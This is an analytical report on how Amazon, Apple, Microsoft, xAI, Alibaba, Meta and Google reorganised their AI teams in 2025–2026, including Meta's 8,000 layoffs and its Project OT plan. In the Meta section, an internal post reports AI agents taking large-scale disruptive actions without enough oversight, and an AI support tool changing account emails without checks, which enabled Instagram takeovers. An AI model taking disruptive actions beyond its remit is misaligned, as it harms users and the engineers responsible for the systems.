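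On 22 July, Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in the AGI organisation. A spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers" but did not say how many people would lose their jobs (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). The same week, Amazon said it was closing the San Francisco site. It had founded the AGI Lab 19 months earlier. GeekWire reported that the lab had employed about 80 people at its peak and that more than a dozen of those who came from Adept had already left.

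Within days, Amazon had begun to retire most of its Nova models, including Premier, the most powerful, and the image and video generators. Existing customers could keep using them, but Amazon would no longer put much work into improving them. Some staff called this "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, now called Frontier Model Research, to build a single new flagship model.

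Jassy had praised Prasad in December for building twelve models in two years, but seven months later Amazon was treating that variety as a problem. The reasoning resembles Google's in 2023, when Jeff Dean complained that separate projects were splitting up the company's chips and people. Amazon could also be selective about its own models because its cloud business sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many others, so it earns money from AI whether or not customers like Nova.

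Abbeel's group released Ergo, an open model, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its competitors on public tests and on private tests, which Amazon built from work in its own businesses and kept out of the training data.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
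| AI SWE (Amazon's, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Ergo is the best American open model on all seven coding tests that Amazon reported. On DeepSWE it beats two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not a third, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 75.2. It trails all three badly on Amazon's private tests, even though they use tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which ought to suit an Amazon model.

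Ergo was, however, faster and cheaper than Kimi on AI SWE, averaging 14.3 minutes and $1.41 a task against Kimi's 21.7 minutes and $1.58. The low cost is consistent with DeSantis's argument about chips, but a well-designed model can be cheap to run on any company's chips.

### Apple divides its AI organisation

On 1 December 2025 Apple announced that John Giannandrea, its head of AI since 2018, was stepping down and would retire in the spring. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) describes Apple as entering generative AI two years after ChatGPT and then struggling to catch up. In March 2025 Apple had postponed a much-advertised improvement to Siri, its voice assistant, and removed Siri from Giannandrea's control.

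Apple did not appoint another executive to run all of Giannandrea's teams. It divided them.

- Amar Subramanya took over Apple's foundation models, its machine-learning research and the team that tests AI for safety. He reports to Craig Federighi, the head of software, who already had Siri.
- The remaining teams went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services. Apple said this would bring them closer to similar groups.

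Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for the Gemini assistant, and a few months at Microsoft. In Fortune, Smith (2025) called his appointment one of Apple's most consequential leadership changes since it launched its AI features in 2024. Yet his post is a step lower than that of Giannandrea, who had reported to the chief executive. Apple now treats its models more as part of its software than as a separate field. Meta did something similar in 2022, and the approach makes sense for a company that wants AI mainly to improve its phones.

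The team Subramanya inherited had been losing people for months. Ruoming Pang, who led the roughly 100 people working on Apple's foundation models, left for Meta in July 2025. Bloomberg put his pay package at more than $200 million over several years. About a dozen AI staff had gone to competitors by the end of August, according to the Financial Times. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that at least four more researchers had left, along with a senior Siri executive.

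Apple and Google announced on 12 January 2026 that Apple would base its next foundation models on Google's Gemini under a multi-year agreement. Apple said it had found Google's technology the most capable foundation for its models. Neither company gave a price, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

Apple's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, less than a tenth of Amazon's in 2025, and it had almost $99 billion of free cash flow. Data-centre costs were therefore not straining its finances when it broke up its AI organisation and lost many of its model researchers. It may have lost them partly because it spent too little. The New York Times reported in 2025 that, two years earlier, Apple's finance chief had cut back a plan to double the AI team's chip budget. Researchers who want to train very large models have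 a reason to leave a company that won't pay for the computers they need, even without a very large pay offer from elsewhere.

Renting a model from Google for $1 billion a year looks cheap for Apple. The sum is less than three days of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025, and Google pays Apple far more than that to be the default search engine on the iPhone. Apple can also change supplier if another company's model becomes better. But Apple now depends on the maker of Android, its main competitor in phones, for a feature that may decide which phone people buy. It also still needs its own researchers to fit the models to its devices, and will have to persuade them that this work is interesting.

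### Microsoft separates its models from Copilot

Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for its best models since 2019. In October 2025 a revised agreement between the two companies gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. On 6 November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became its chief scientist. Suleyman said the team would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that had superhuman ability in fields such as medicine but remained under human control.

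At that point Suleyman ran both the new team and the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, while other executives ran the version sold to businesses. On 17 March 2026 Satya Nadella combined the two versions under Jacob Andreou, who had worked for Suleyman and would now report to Nadella. Suleyman remained responsible for Microsoft's AI models.

Nadella and Suleyman both presented this as a way to focus. Customers would get one Copilot instead of two that behaved differently, and Suleyman could spend all his time on frontier models. His job also shrank, because he lost the products he had been hired to run. The two accounts are compatible, as they were for Jeff Dean at Google in 2023. Copilot had disappointed, though the figures Microsoft reported in January were for the business version in its office software, which Suleyman did not run. That version had 15 million paid seats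 out of more than 450 million business subscriptions, or about 3%.

Microsoft's new structure moves its assistant away from its model researchers. Google did the opposite in October 2024, when it moved the Gemini app to its model researchers so that they would learn faster from users' complaints. The separation may do less harm at Microsoft, because Copilot mostly ran on OpenAI's models and Suleyman's team learned little about its own models from complaints about Copilot.

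In April, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 7% of its American employees, its first such offer on this scale. Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, calculated that about 8,750 of 125,000 people were eligible. Employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70, though the offer excluded some senior staff and people on sales incentives. Amy Coleman, the head of human resources, wrote about keeping up the pace of work and "simplifying". Wagner and Ford attributed the offer to the cost of AI, as Microsoft was racing to build data centres around the world.

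Almost no one on the superintelligence team qualified under the age rule. Someone who joined Microsoft at 25 and stayed would qualify at 47 and a half, but someone who came from Inflection in March 2024 had only two years of service and would have had to be 68. Microsoft's older research laboratories, which date from 1991, had far more eligible employees. Because employees chose whether to accept, Microsoft could not decide whose knowledge it would lose, and people who could easily find another job had the most reason to take the money.

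### xAI loses its founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, most of them researchers from Google, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. The company made its first large job cut in September 2025, when it dismissed at least 500 of the annotators who wrote and rated example answers for its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider, which broke the story, reported that the annotation team had about 1,500 people. xAI told the annotators that it needed specialists more than generalists, and said it would increase the number of specialists tenfold.

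That reason is plausible, because almost anyone can judge whether a chatbot was polite, but it takes a mathematician to find the mistake in a long proof, and by 2025 the easy mistakes were becoming rare. Saving money is a less likely motive. If each annotator cost $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the cut saved $50 million a year. Bloomberg had reported in June that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month, so that saving would have covered about a day and a half of spending. In January 2026 the company raised another $20 billion, largely for compute.

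SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk said he wanted to put data centres in orbit, where they could run on sunlight. SpaceX's profitable satellite business could also help pay for xAI's chips, which seems a more immediate advantage.

Within days Musk had divided xAI into four teams, working on Grok, coding, image and video generation, and Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do the work of an entire software company. He said that a growing company had to reorganise to keep working quickly, and that some people had left as a result. Two founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that week that they were leaving, bringing the departures to half of the original twelve. In March Musk wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. By the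 end of that month he was the only founder left, according to Business Insider.

The founders left for different reasons. Greg Yang stepped back in January because he had Lyme disease, and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025 to start an investment firm. Those who held shares could also expect to become very rich when SpaceX went public, so they needed a salary less. Still, losing all eleven in under two years is unusual even in this industry.

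At xAI, researchers who could use the chips well were probably scarcer than the chips. In April SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, for $60 billion, which would bring in a new group of people who knew how to build AI for programmers. In May Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, which had more than 200,000 GPUs. Musk said that xAI had moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, but a company short of compute would hardly have rented that many GPUs to a competitor.

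### Alibaba and the head of Qwen

Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, and developers worldwide build on them. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, announced on X in early March 2026 that he was stepping down. Several colleagues left at about the same time, including Yu Bowen, who led post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason well.

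Chinese press reports connected Lin's exit with a plan to reorganise his team. Lin had preferred one closely knit group to take a model through every stage of training. The plan would have given him a narrower job, with separate groups specialising in pretraining, post-training, text, images and so on, and working across the whole family of models. Specialist groups avoid solving the same problem several times. But when a finished model makes mistakes, each group may blame another's stage, and nobody below the head of the laboratory can change the whole process.

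Chief executive Eddie Wu accepted Lin's resignation in a letter to staff and said Zhou Jingren would continue to lead the Tongyi laboratory, where the Qwen team worked. Wu also set up a small group, including himself and Zhou, to coordinate the company's resources for its models. He promised to keep releasing open models and to spend more on AI research. Alibaba announced no job cuts with Lin's exit. In February 2025, it had committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure.

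On 16 March Wu went further and created a business group called Alibaba Token Hub, named after the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. The group, which Wu led himself, combined the laboratory, the Qwen app, an AI service for offices and the business that sells access to Alibaba's models. This moved Alibaba's researchers closer to its products, while Microsoft did the opposite with its own researchers that week.

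Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had reorganised its model team under an outsider three months earlier, in December 2025. Yao Shunyu, a researcher in his twenties from OpenAI, became its chief AI scientist, reporting to the company's president, Martin Lau. He also took charge of two departments, one for large language models and one for the infrastructure that trains them. Tencent was behind Alibaba in models and had less to lose by starting again. Like Amazon that month, Tencent put its models and their infrastructure under one person, but it chose a model researcher, while Amazon chose an infrastructure manager.

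### The five cases compared

| Firm | Change in structure | Who left, who took over | Jobs | Spending | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Joined models, chips and quantum computing, then dropped most Nova models | Prasad and Luan left; DeSantis and Abbeel took over | About 30,000 across the company, plus an undisclosed number in AGI | About $200bn planned for 2026 | Fewer layers; sharper focus |
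| Apple | Divided its AI teams among three executives | Giannandrea left; Subramanya took over the models | No cuts announced | $12.7bn in the year to September 2025 | Closer links with similar teams |
| Microsoft | Separated model-building from Copilot | Suleyman kept the models; Andreou took over Copilot | Buyouts offered to about 8,750 | $175bn planned for 2026, as of July | One Copilot; more time for models |
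| xAI | Became part of SpaceX and split into four teams | All eleven other founders left; Musk stayed in charge | At least 500 annotators | Up to $88bn planned by SpaceX for 2026 | Specialist tutors; speed |
| Alibaba | Joined its laboratory with its AI products | Lin left; Zhou kept the laboratory, under Wu | No cuts announced | 380bn yuan over three years | Coordination of resources |

Senior people left four of the five firms, and at the fifth, Microsoft, Suleyman's job shrank. Three chief executives, Jassy, Nadella and Wu, each put an important part of the work directly under themselves, and Musk already ran xAI. None of the firms announced a cut in compute spending.

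Large job cuts were less common. Only Amazon and xAI are known to have dismissed many people who worked on models, and many of those people prepared data. The firms also placed their model teams differently. Amazon put its team with the chip designers, Apple with software and Alibaba with the products, while Microsoft moved its team away from its main product. If one arrangement were clearly best, the other firms would probably have copied it by now.

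All five companies were behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they reorganised. That explains the changes at least as well as the price of chips does, because Apple also reorganised and had bought hardly any chips.

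## Meta's 8,000 job cuts and cancelled second round, 2026

Meta was more open about money than Amazon and Microsoft, which explained their staff cuts mostly in terms of focus and management layers. On 23 April 2026 Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees that the company would lay off about 10% of them, some 8,000 people, on 20 May. She wrote in a memo that the cuts would help Meta run more efficiently and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making" (Ruwitch, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified those investments as heavy spending on AI. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 vacancies.

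On the day of the layoffs, an unnamed source said that Meta was moving another 7,000 employees to AI teams, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Reuters had seen a memo about four new teams that would build AI tools and apps. Meta's spokesperson wouldn't say which teams were growing. In August the company confirmed that it had moved "thousands of employees" to several new teams, but gave no exact number.

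Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, so the layoffs and moves together affected about 19% of them. It reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, but that count included about 8,000 people it had laid off. Without them the company had about 67,500, or 13% fewer than in March. The May layoffs account for most of that fall, and the other 2,500 or so departures probably include some of the 700 people Meta laid off in April from Reality Labs, its headset division.

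### What the layoffs saved

In March, Reuters reported that Meta was considering job cuts of 20% or more, which Meta dismissed as "speculative". JPMorgan analysts estimated that cuts of that size would save $5 billion to $6 billion a year, assuming that each employee cost $300,000 to $400,000, according to Invezz's *Meta rises on report of 20% layoffs* (2026). Bank of America's estimate was $7 billion to $8 billion, according to AllMind's *Wall Street gets more bullish on Meta after layoffs report*.

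Both banks estimated the effect of cutting about 16,000 jobs, according to Asianet Newsable, but Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta AI Layoffs 2026* applies Bank of America's figure to the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in April. That would mean each job cost Meta $875,000 to $1 million a year, which is far too high for an average employee. KeyBank estimated that the actual cut of about 7,900 jobs, at $300,000 to $700,000 each, would save between $2 billion and $5.5 billion a year, according to Traders Union's *Meta layoffs could generate $5.5B in annual savings, Brian Sozzi notes*.

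These savings look small beside Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, which had a midpoint of $135 billion at the end of April. Since the start of 2025, Meta has assumed that most of its servers last 5.5 years, so if it spent the whole $135 billion on servers, depreciation would rise by about $24.5 billion a year.

| Estimate | Jobs | Saving per year | Share of $135bn | Share of $24.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
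| JPMorgan | about 16,000 | $5–6bn | 4% | 20–24% |
| Bank of America | about 16,000 | $7–8bn | 5–6% | 29–33% |
| Bank of America, halved to fit the actual cut | about 8,000 | $3.5–4bn | 3% | 14–16% |
| KeyBank | about 7,900 | $2–5.5bn | 1–4% | 8–22% |

The May layoffs probably covered about a sixth of the extra depreciation from one year's spending. The 20% cut might have covered almost a third.

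The $24.5 billion is too high, because Meta also buys land, buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than servers. If 65% of the money goes on servers and network equipment, as at Alphabet, and the rest lasts 25 years on average, the extra depreciation is about $18 billion a year. The halved Bank of America figure covers about a fifth of that. Depreciation also starts only when the equipment goes into use, so much of it will come in 2027 or later. But Meta is likely to spend at least as much again next year, which would add more depreciation while the saving from the layoffs stayed the same.

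About a week after Gale's memo, Meta (2026) raised its planned capital expenditure from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. The $10 billion increase was nearly twice KeyBank's highest estimate of the yearly saving from the layoffs. Meta left its forecast for total expenses unchanged, so it had either already included the savings in that forecast or expected to spend them elsewhere.

Meta intended to spend part of the savings from the layoffs on large pay packages for top AI engineers, TechSpot reports, citing people familiar with the planning. Its human resources staff had a tool for identifying "Irreplaceable Talent". Stock-based pay came to $7.7 billion in the second quarter, $2.8 billion more than a year earlier, although Meta had slightly fewer employees. If that increase continued for a full year, it would cost $11 billion, twice KeyBank's highest estimate of what the layoffs could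 save. Part of the increase may be temporary, but the average remaining employee was clearly becoming much more expensive.

### Why cut jobs if the saving is so small?

Meta had far larger sources of cash than layoffs. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. It also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Either amount would pay for more data centres than four years of savings from the layoffs, even on KeyBank's highest estimate.

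Neither of them raises operating profit, however, while job cuts do. Meta had promised investors higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025. Bank of America thought Meta needed the larger cut to reach that target, according to Asianet Newsable. JPMorgan calculated that the cut could add about $2 to the $31.50 in earnings per share it already expected for 2027. That 6% increase matters to shareholders, even if the same money would pay for only about two weeks of data-centre construction.

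I find it hard to avoid the conclusion

 that Gale's word "offset" referred mainly to profit, since Meta was raising its cash elsewhere.

The May cuts were too small and too late to add much to profit in 2026. If the savings began in July, they would total $1 billion to $2.75 billion by the end of the year. After subtracting the $1.18 billion that Meta set aside for severance, the net effect would range from a loss of about $0.2 billion to a gain of about $1.6 billion, compared with operating profit of $41.6 billion in the first half alone. Most of the benefit would come in 2027.

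### Project OT

The May layoffs were the first part of a larger plan, which Katie Paul of Reuters described in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The investigation drew on internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people.

Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up the plan, called Project OT (short for Organization Transformation), in January at their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. They expected AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller, "talent-dense" teams supervising the agents. When Alexandr Wang cut 600 jobs in October 2025, he had argued that small teams decide faster. Project OT depended on a much stronger claim, that small teams with agents could do the work of large ones.

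Executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Layoffs would account for only part of this, because executives also planned to move people to new units, close vacancies and push out employees they rated poorly. One human resources executive projected that the layoffs would match or exceed those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta cut about 25% of its workforce. The first round was due in May and the second in November.

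Meta had already tried parts of this. In 2025 Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, set up five "pods", small teams of two or three engineers and a designer. They used AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks, instead of the usual six-month planning cycle. Other executives, including Naomi Gleit, the head of product, had visited Asia and admired how AI start-ups there organised themselves.

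By October 2025 managers were circulating an "AI-Native Playbook", according to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. The playbook recommended replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people, all titled "builder". One senior manager would oversee 30 to 50 of them. At least 11 units, including some research teams, had adopted pods by June 2026.

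Pods don't require layoffs, since a firm can divide a team of 15 into three pods and keep everyone. The larger saving comes from having fewer managers. A hypothetical unit of 1,000 people with one manager for every ten employees has about 100 managers, but would need only 25 at one for every 40. It could cut 75 management jobs, or 7.5% of its staff, without AI agents taking over any work.

Somebody still has to settle priorities and notice when a colleague is struggling. At Meta this fell to pod leads, who had no formal authority. One complained of "not getting access to ratings & manager tools".

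### What Reuters could and could not establish

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for a second round of layoffs in November. Meta went ahead with the first round the next day, laying off 8,000 people. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Project OT existed | Meta confirmed it |
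| Some scenarios cut teams by up to 60% | Meta confirmed it, but would not name the teams |
| Layoffs of 25% or more | One executive's projection, in an internal document |
| Rounds in May and November | Internal planning documents |
| Cancellation on 19 May | One internal document |
| Size of the November round | Meta had not settled it |
| Zuckerberg's reason for cancelling | Reuters could not establish it |
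| Meta's present plans for its workforce | Reuters could not establish them |

Meta described Project OT in less dramatic terms, as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work, such as producing training data. It said it had asked some teams to plan for different scenarios, had excluded several major units, and had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. "We didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," it told Reuters. This is a fair point, because large companies often make plans they don't carry out. But Project OT was more than a planning exercise, since Meta had planned two rounds of cuts and carried out the first on schedule.

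Orosz (2026) guesses in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta planned to lay off 30% to 40% of the company, which is more than the evidence supports. The executive's projection of 25% would have meant cutting about 19,500 people, roughly 11,500 of them after May.

Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, writes that Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not deliver, but also reports that Reuters could not find out what changed Zuckerberg's mind. Disappointment with AI agents is a plausible reason, since he told staff at a town hall in July that agents had not "accelerated" as quickly as he had expected.

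The timing of the cancellation fits employee anger better than trouble with AI-generated code. Meta's engineers had been reporting that trouble since March, so Zuckerberg had little reason to wait until the last night if it was his main concern. By May many employees were in open revolt, and he was about to dismiss 8,000 of their colleagues. He could calm the rest by promising that no second round would follow. In his memo after the layoffs, he wrote that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and that people needed more stability. He also gave up little by cancelling, because he could restart the planning later.

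Both reasons may have contributed, and some investors were also asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that agents can't replace employees. Meta's own data on its software is more useful for judging whether they can.

### More code, but not many more features

In the year to mid-2026, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, according to a post by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. New or improved features that reached users rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent on them rose by 70%. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

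An increase of 36% is large by the standards of most companies, and close to the 30% rise in output per engineer that Susan Li had reported in January, but it was far less than Project OT required. If managers cut a team by 60% and want the same output, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much (1 / 0.4). Meta's headcount barely changed during the year, so its growth in total output is a reasonable guide to growth per person.

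| Measure | Rise in output per person | Staff needed for the old output | Possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features reaching users | 36% | 74% | 26% |
| Needed for Project OT's largest cuts | 150% | 40% | 60% |
| Code changes | 220% | 31% | 69% |

An executive who looked only at the code would have concluded that cuts of 60% were feasible, but the change in features would have supported cuts of only about 25%. Even that figure assumes that AI caused the whole increase and that the extra incidents did not matter.

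The difference between code and features is less strange than it looks. Writing code is only part of the work of producing a feature. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it, release it and fix what breaks. Suppose that writing code takes a share *s* of the work, and AI makes it *k* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Output then grows by a factor of

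1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If *s* is 0.4 and *k* is 3.2, which matches the growth in Meta's code, the factor is 1 / (0.6 + 0.125), or about 1.38. That is close to the 36% that Meta measured, though the 0.4 is a guess. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the factor could not exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, which would allow a 40% cut. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. Justifying a 60% cut to teams would have required Meta's agents to speed up reviewing, testing and decisions as well.

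The incident figures are harder to interpret. Code changes grew much faster than incidents, so incidents per change fell by more than half. The average change may have become safer, or just smaller. But on-call engineers have to handle every incident, and each one took them about 21% longer than before.

Some of the problems were a new kind. In April, one employee warned in an internal post that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Infrastructure teams had reported "reliability warning signs" in March, two months before the layoffs, so the layoffs can't have caused the early trouble. But the layoffs may have made it worse by removing people who knew how to fix it.

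### Two studies of programmers' output

Meta's figures compare one year with another at a single company, and much else changed in that time. Two studies from 2026 help show whether Meta was unusual.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is the more encouraging result for a company that wants smaller teams. However, the firm had told staff to raise the same number that the researchers counted, and a developer can raise it by splitting one large change into two. And if the total doubles while the share of bad changes stays the same, colleagues have twice as many bad changes to find and reverse.

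Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September.

| | Early stage | Later stage | Quality or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal data | Code changes up 220% | Features up 36% | Major incidents up 40% |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer doubled | Not comparable | Share reversed did not rise |
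| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity up by as much as 180% | Releases up 30% | Downloads did not keep pace |

In both Meta's figures and those from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, the early measure grew about six times as much as the later one. This similarity suggests that Meta's problem had causes beyond poor management or a rebellious staff. The comparison is rough, though, because a feature on Instagram differs from a release of a separate program, and 180% is the top of a range.

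Their finding about downloads casts doubt even on the count of features, which overstates the gain if AI helps a company release more software that few people want. Meta's revenue rose 28% in the second quarter because it showed 14% more advertisements and charged 12% more for each, but its accounts don't show how much of this came from new features.

Agents also cost money to run. In June, Meta told staff it would limit their use of AI tools, weeks after urging them to use more, according to The Information (2026). The company's internal AI costs had reached billions of dollars. A bill of $2 billion a year would be about $30,000 for each remaining employee, and would cancel out the savings from the layoffs if KeyBank's lowest estimate of those savings is right.

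### Engineers who produce training data

The 7,000 reassignments may have mattered more to Meta's frontier models than the layoffs did. Some of the reassigned engineers wrote software problems for training AI models at Applied AI Engineering, an organisation Meta had set up in March under Maher Saba.

A typical problem of this kind is a real program with a fault or a missing feature, and tests that check whether a solution works. During training, the model attempts the problem many times, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that pass. The problem must be difficult but solvable, and the tests must not accept a solution that merely looks right. Experienced engineers, of whom Meta employed thousands, are good at writing such problems. The company said the unit's data helped train a model it released in July, presumably Muse Spark 1.1.

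This was an expensive way to get data. At KeyBank's range of $300,000 to $700,000 per person, the 7,000 people Meta moved into AI work cost between $2.1 billion and $4.9 billion a year, about as much as the layoffs saved. Some of the new teams built tools and apps instead of writing training problems. Meta's capital expenditure does not include these payroll costs.

Orosz reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to this work, on top of the layoffs. TechSpot reports that some units shrank by up to 30%, but counts transfers and layoffs together. Orosz also talked to teams whose key engineers had moved and taken essential knowledge with them. Unlike dismissed staff, those engineers still worked for Meta and could answer questions. Some of them found the new work repetitive, and Meta later let some return to their old teams.

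### Morale and the Instagram failure

Meta required tracking software on its American employees' devices to record their keystrokes and mouse movements. It would use the recordings to teach AI agents to use a computer as a person does. Many employees concluded that they were training their own replacements. They filled internal forums with complaints, and some confronted Bosworth directly. Efforts to organise a union-like response also gained support.

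The share of favourable answers in Meta's half-yearly survey fell from 74% to 55%, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. This 19-point fall is serious for a company that depends on people who can easily find work elsewhere. After the March report of a 20% cut, managers had made things worse by saying little except that jobs would "evolve". In April, Gale gave four weeks' notice of the layoffs, which was more honest but left 78,000 people wondering whether they would be among the 8,000 to lose their jobs.

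In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer-support tool to take over several well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from Barack Obama's White House. According to Orosz, an attacker asked the tool to replace the email address on someone else's account, and it did so without checking who was asking. The attacker could then reset the password.

Orosz connects this and other failures with the layoffs and transfers, and overworked teams do make more mistakes. But nobody has shown that the people who would have caught this failure had left. A simpler explanation is that Meta let an AI tool change accounts before putting proper checks around it, a mistake that a company in a hurry could make even with a full staff.

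Meta has since tried to repair relations with its employees. It paused the tracking programme and improved office perks. Zuckerberg published a long essay on AI's future, and the company ran an advertisement about "betting on people". It kept its plan to spend at least $130 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

At the July meeting Zuckerberg predicted that agents would bring more benefits within three to six months, or by January 2027 at the latest. His assurance about layoffs covers only 2026. If the agents improve as he expects, the case for a second round will grow stronger at about the time he is free to reconsider it.

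## New leaders at Google and a disbanded robotics team at OpenAI, August to December 2026

Google replaced the head of Google DeepMind, its main research unit, on 5 August 2026 and announced no job cuts with the change. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would stop running the unit, which he had led since Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023. Three other senior people also changed jobs or left.

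| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind | Senior vice-president in charge of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google | Co-founder of a start-up |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior fellow at Google | Co-founder of the same start-up |

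Kavukcuoglu now reports to Sundar Pichai and is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and WaveNet, which generated realistic speech. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not inherit the title of chief executive. DeepMind, whose founders once asked Alphabet for legal independence, is now a division under a vice-president.

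Hassabis remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and said he would spend more time on it. He also wrote that artificial general intelligence was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Pichai described Hassabis's role as chair of DeepMind as advising Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, and did not mention anyone reporting to him.

Dean and Ghemawat had built much of the infrastructure behind Google's search engine. Their start-up, named as Discovery Loop in Counterpoint Research's *Google's AI Strategy is in its own 'Discovery Loop'* (2026), aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Google is a founding investor, will sell it cloud computing and plans to do some research with it. In the licence-and-hire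 deals of 2024, large firms paid start-ups to get their researchers, whereas Google is paying to stay on good terms with researchers it is losing.

### The pressure on Gemini

Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent months urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini, according to two people familiar with his remarks cited in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). At a town hall in April, he urged hundreds of employees to make DeepMind move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. Gemini had briefly led the field in November 2025.

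Axios reported that by August the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Some other employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement that lets the American military use Google's technology. Google lost two of Gemini's three technical leaders that summer, as Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and Dean also left.

In July Pichai had also committed Google to a more expensive approach, saying that Gemini's next leap depended on much larger base models (The Decoder, *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*). A base model is the product of pretraining, before any training on particular skills. A much larger one needs a great many chips for a single run, often for months, and other research projects can't use those chips in the meantime. Brin's demand for concentration follows fairly directly from that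 choice, since a laboratory can't make its biggest run ever and also keep every other project fully supplied.

Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Alphabet's revenue had grown by 24% and its cloud revenue by 82%. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026) reported that capital expenditure had made the company's free cash flow negative for the first time. Alphabet still raised its spending plan for the year by $15 billion on 22 July, two weeks before it changed DeepMind's leaders.

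The change cut no teams and dropped no announced projects, so saving money can't explain it. The cash figure may still have mattered, because when a firm spends more than its business brings in, investors want to know when the models will pay for themselves, and managers want someone in charge who focuses almost entirely on that.

### A promotion or a loss?

Pichai said the change would let Google keep Gemini at the frontier under Kavukcuoglu while Hassabis gave his full attention to "shaping the future of AGI". He added that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time outside the company.

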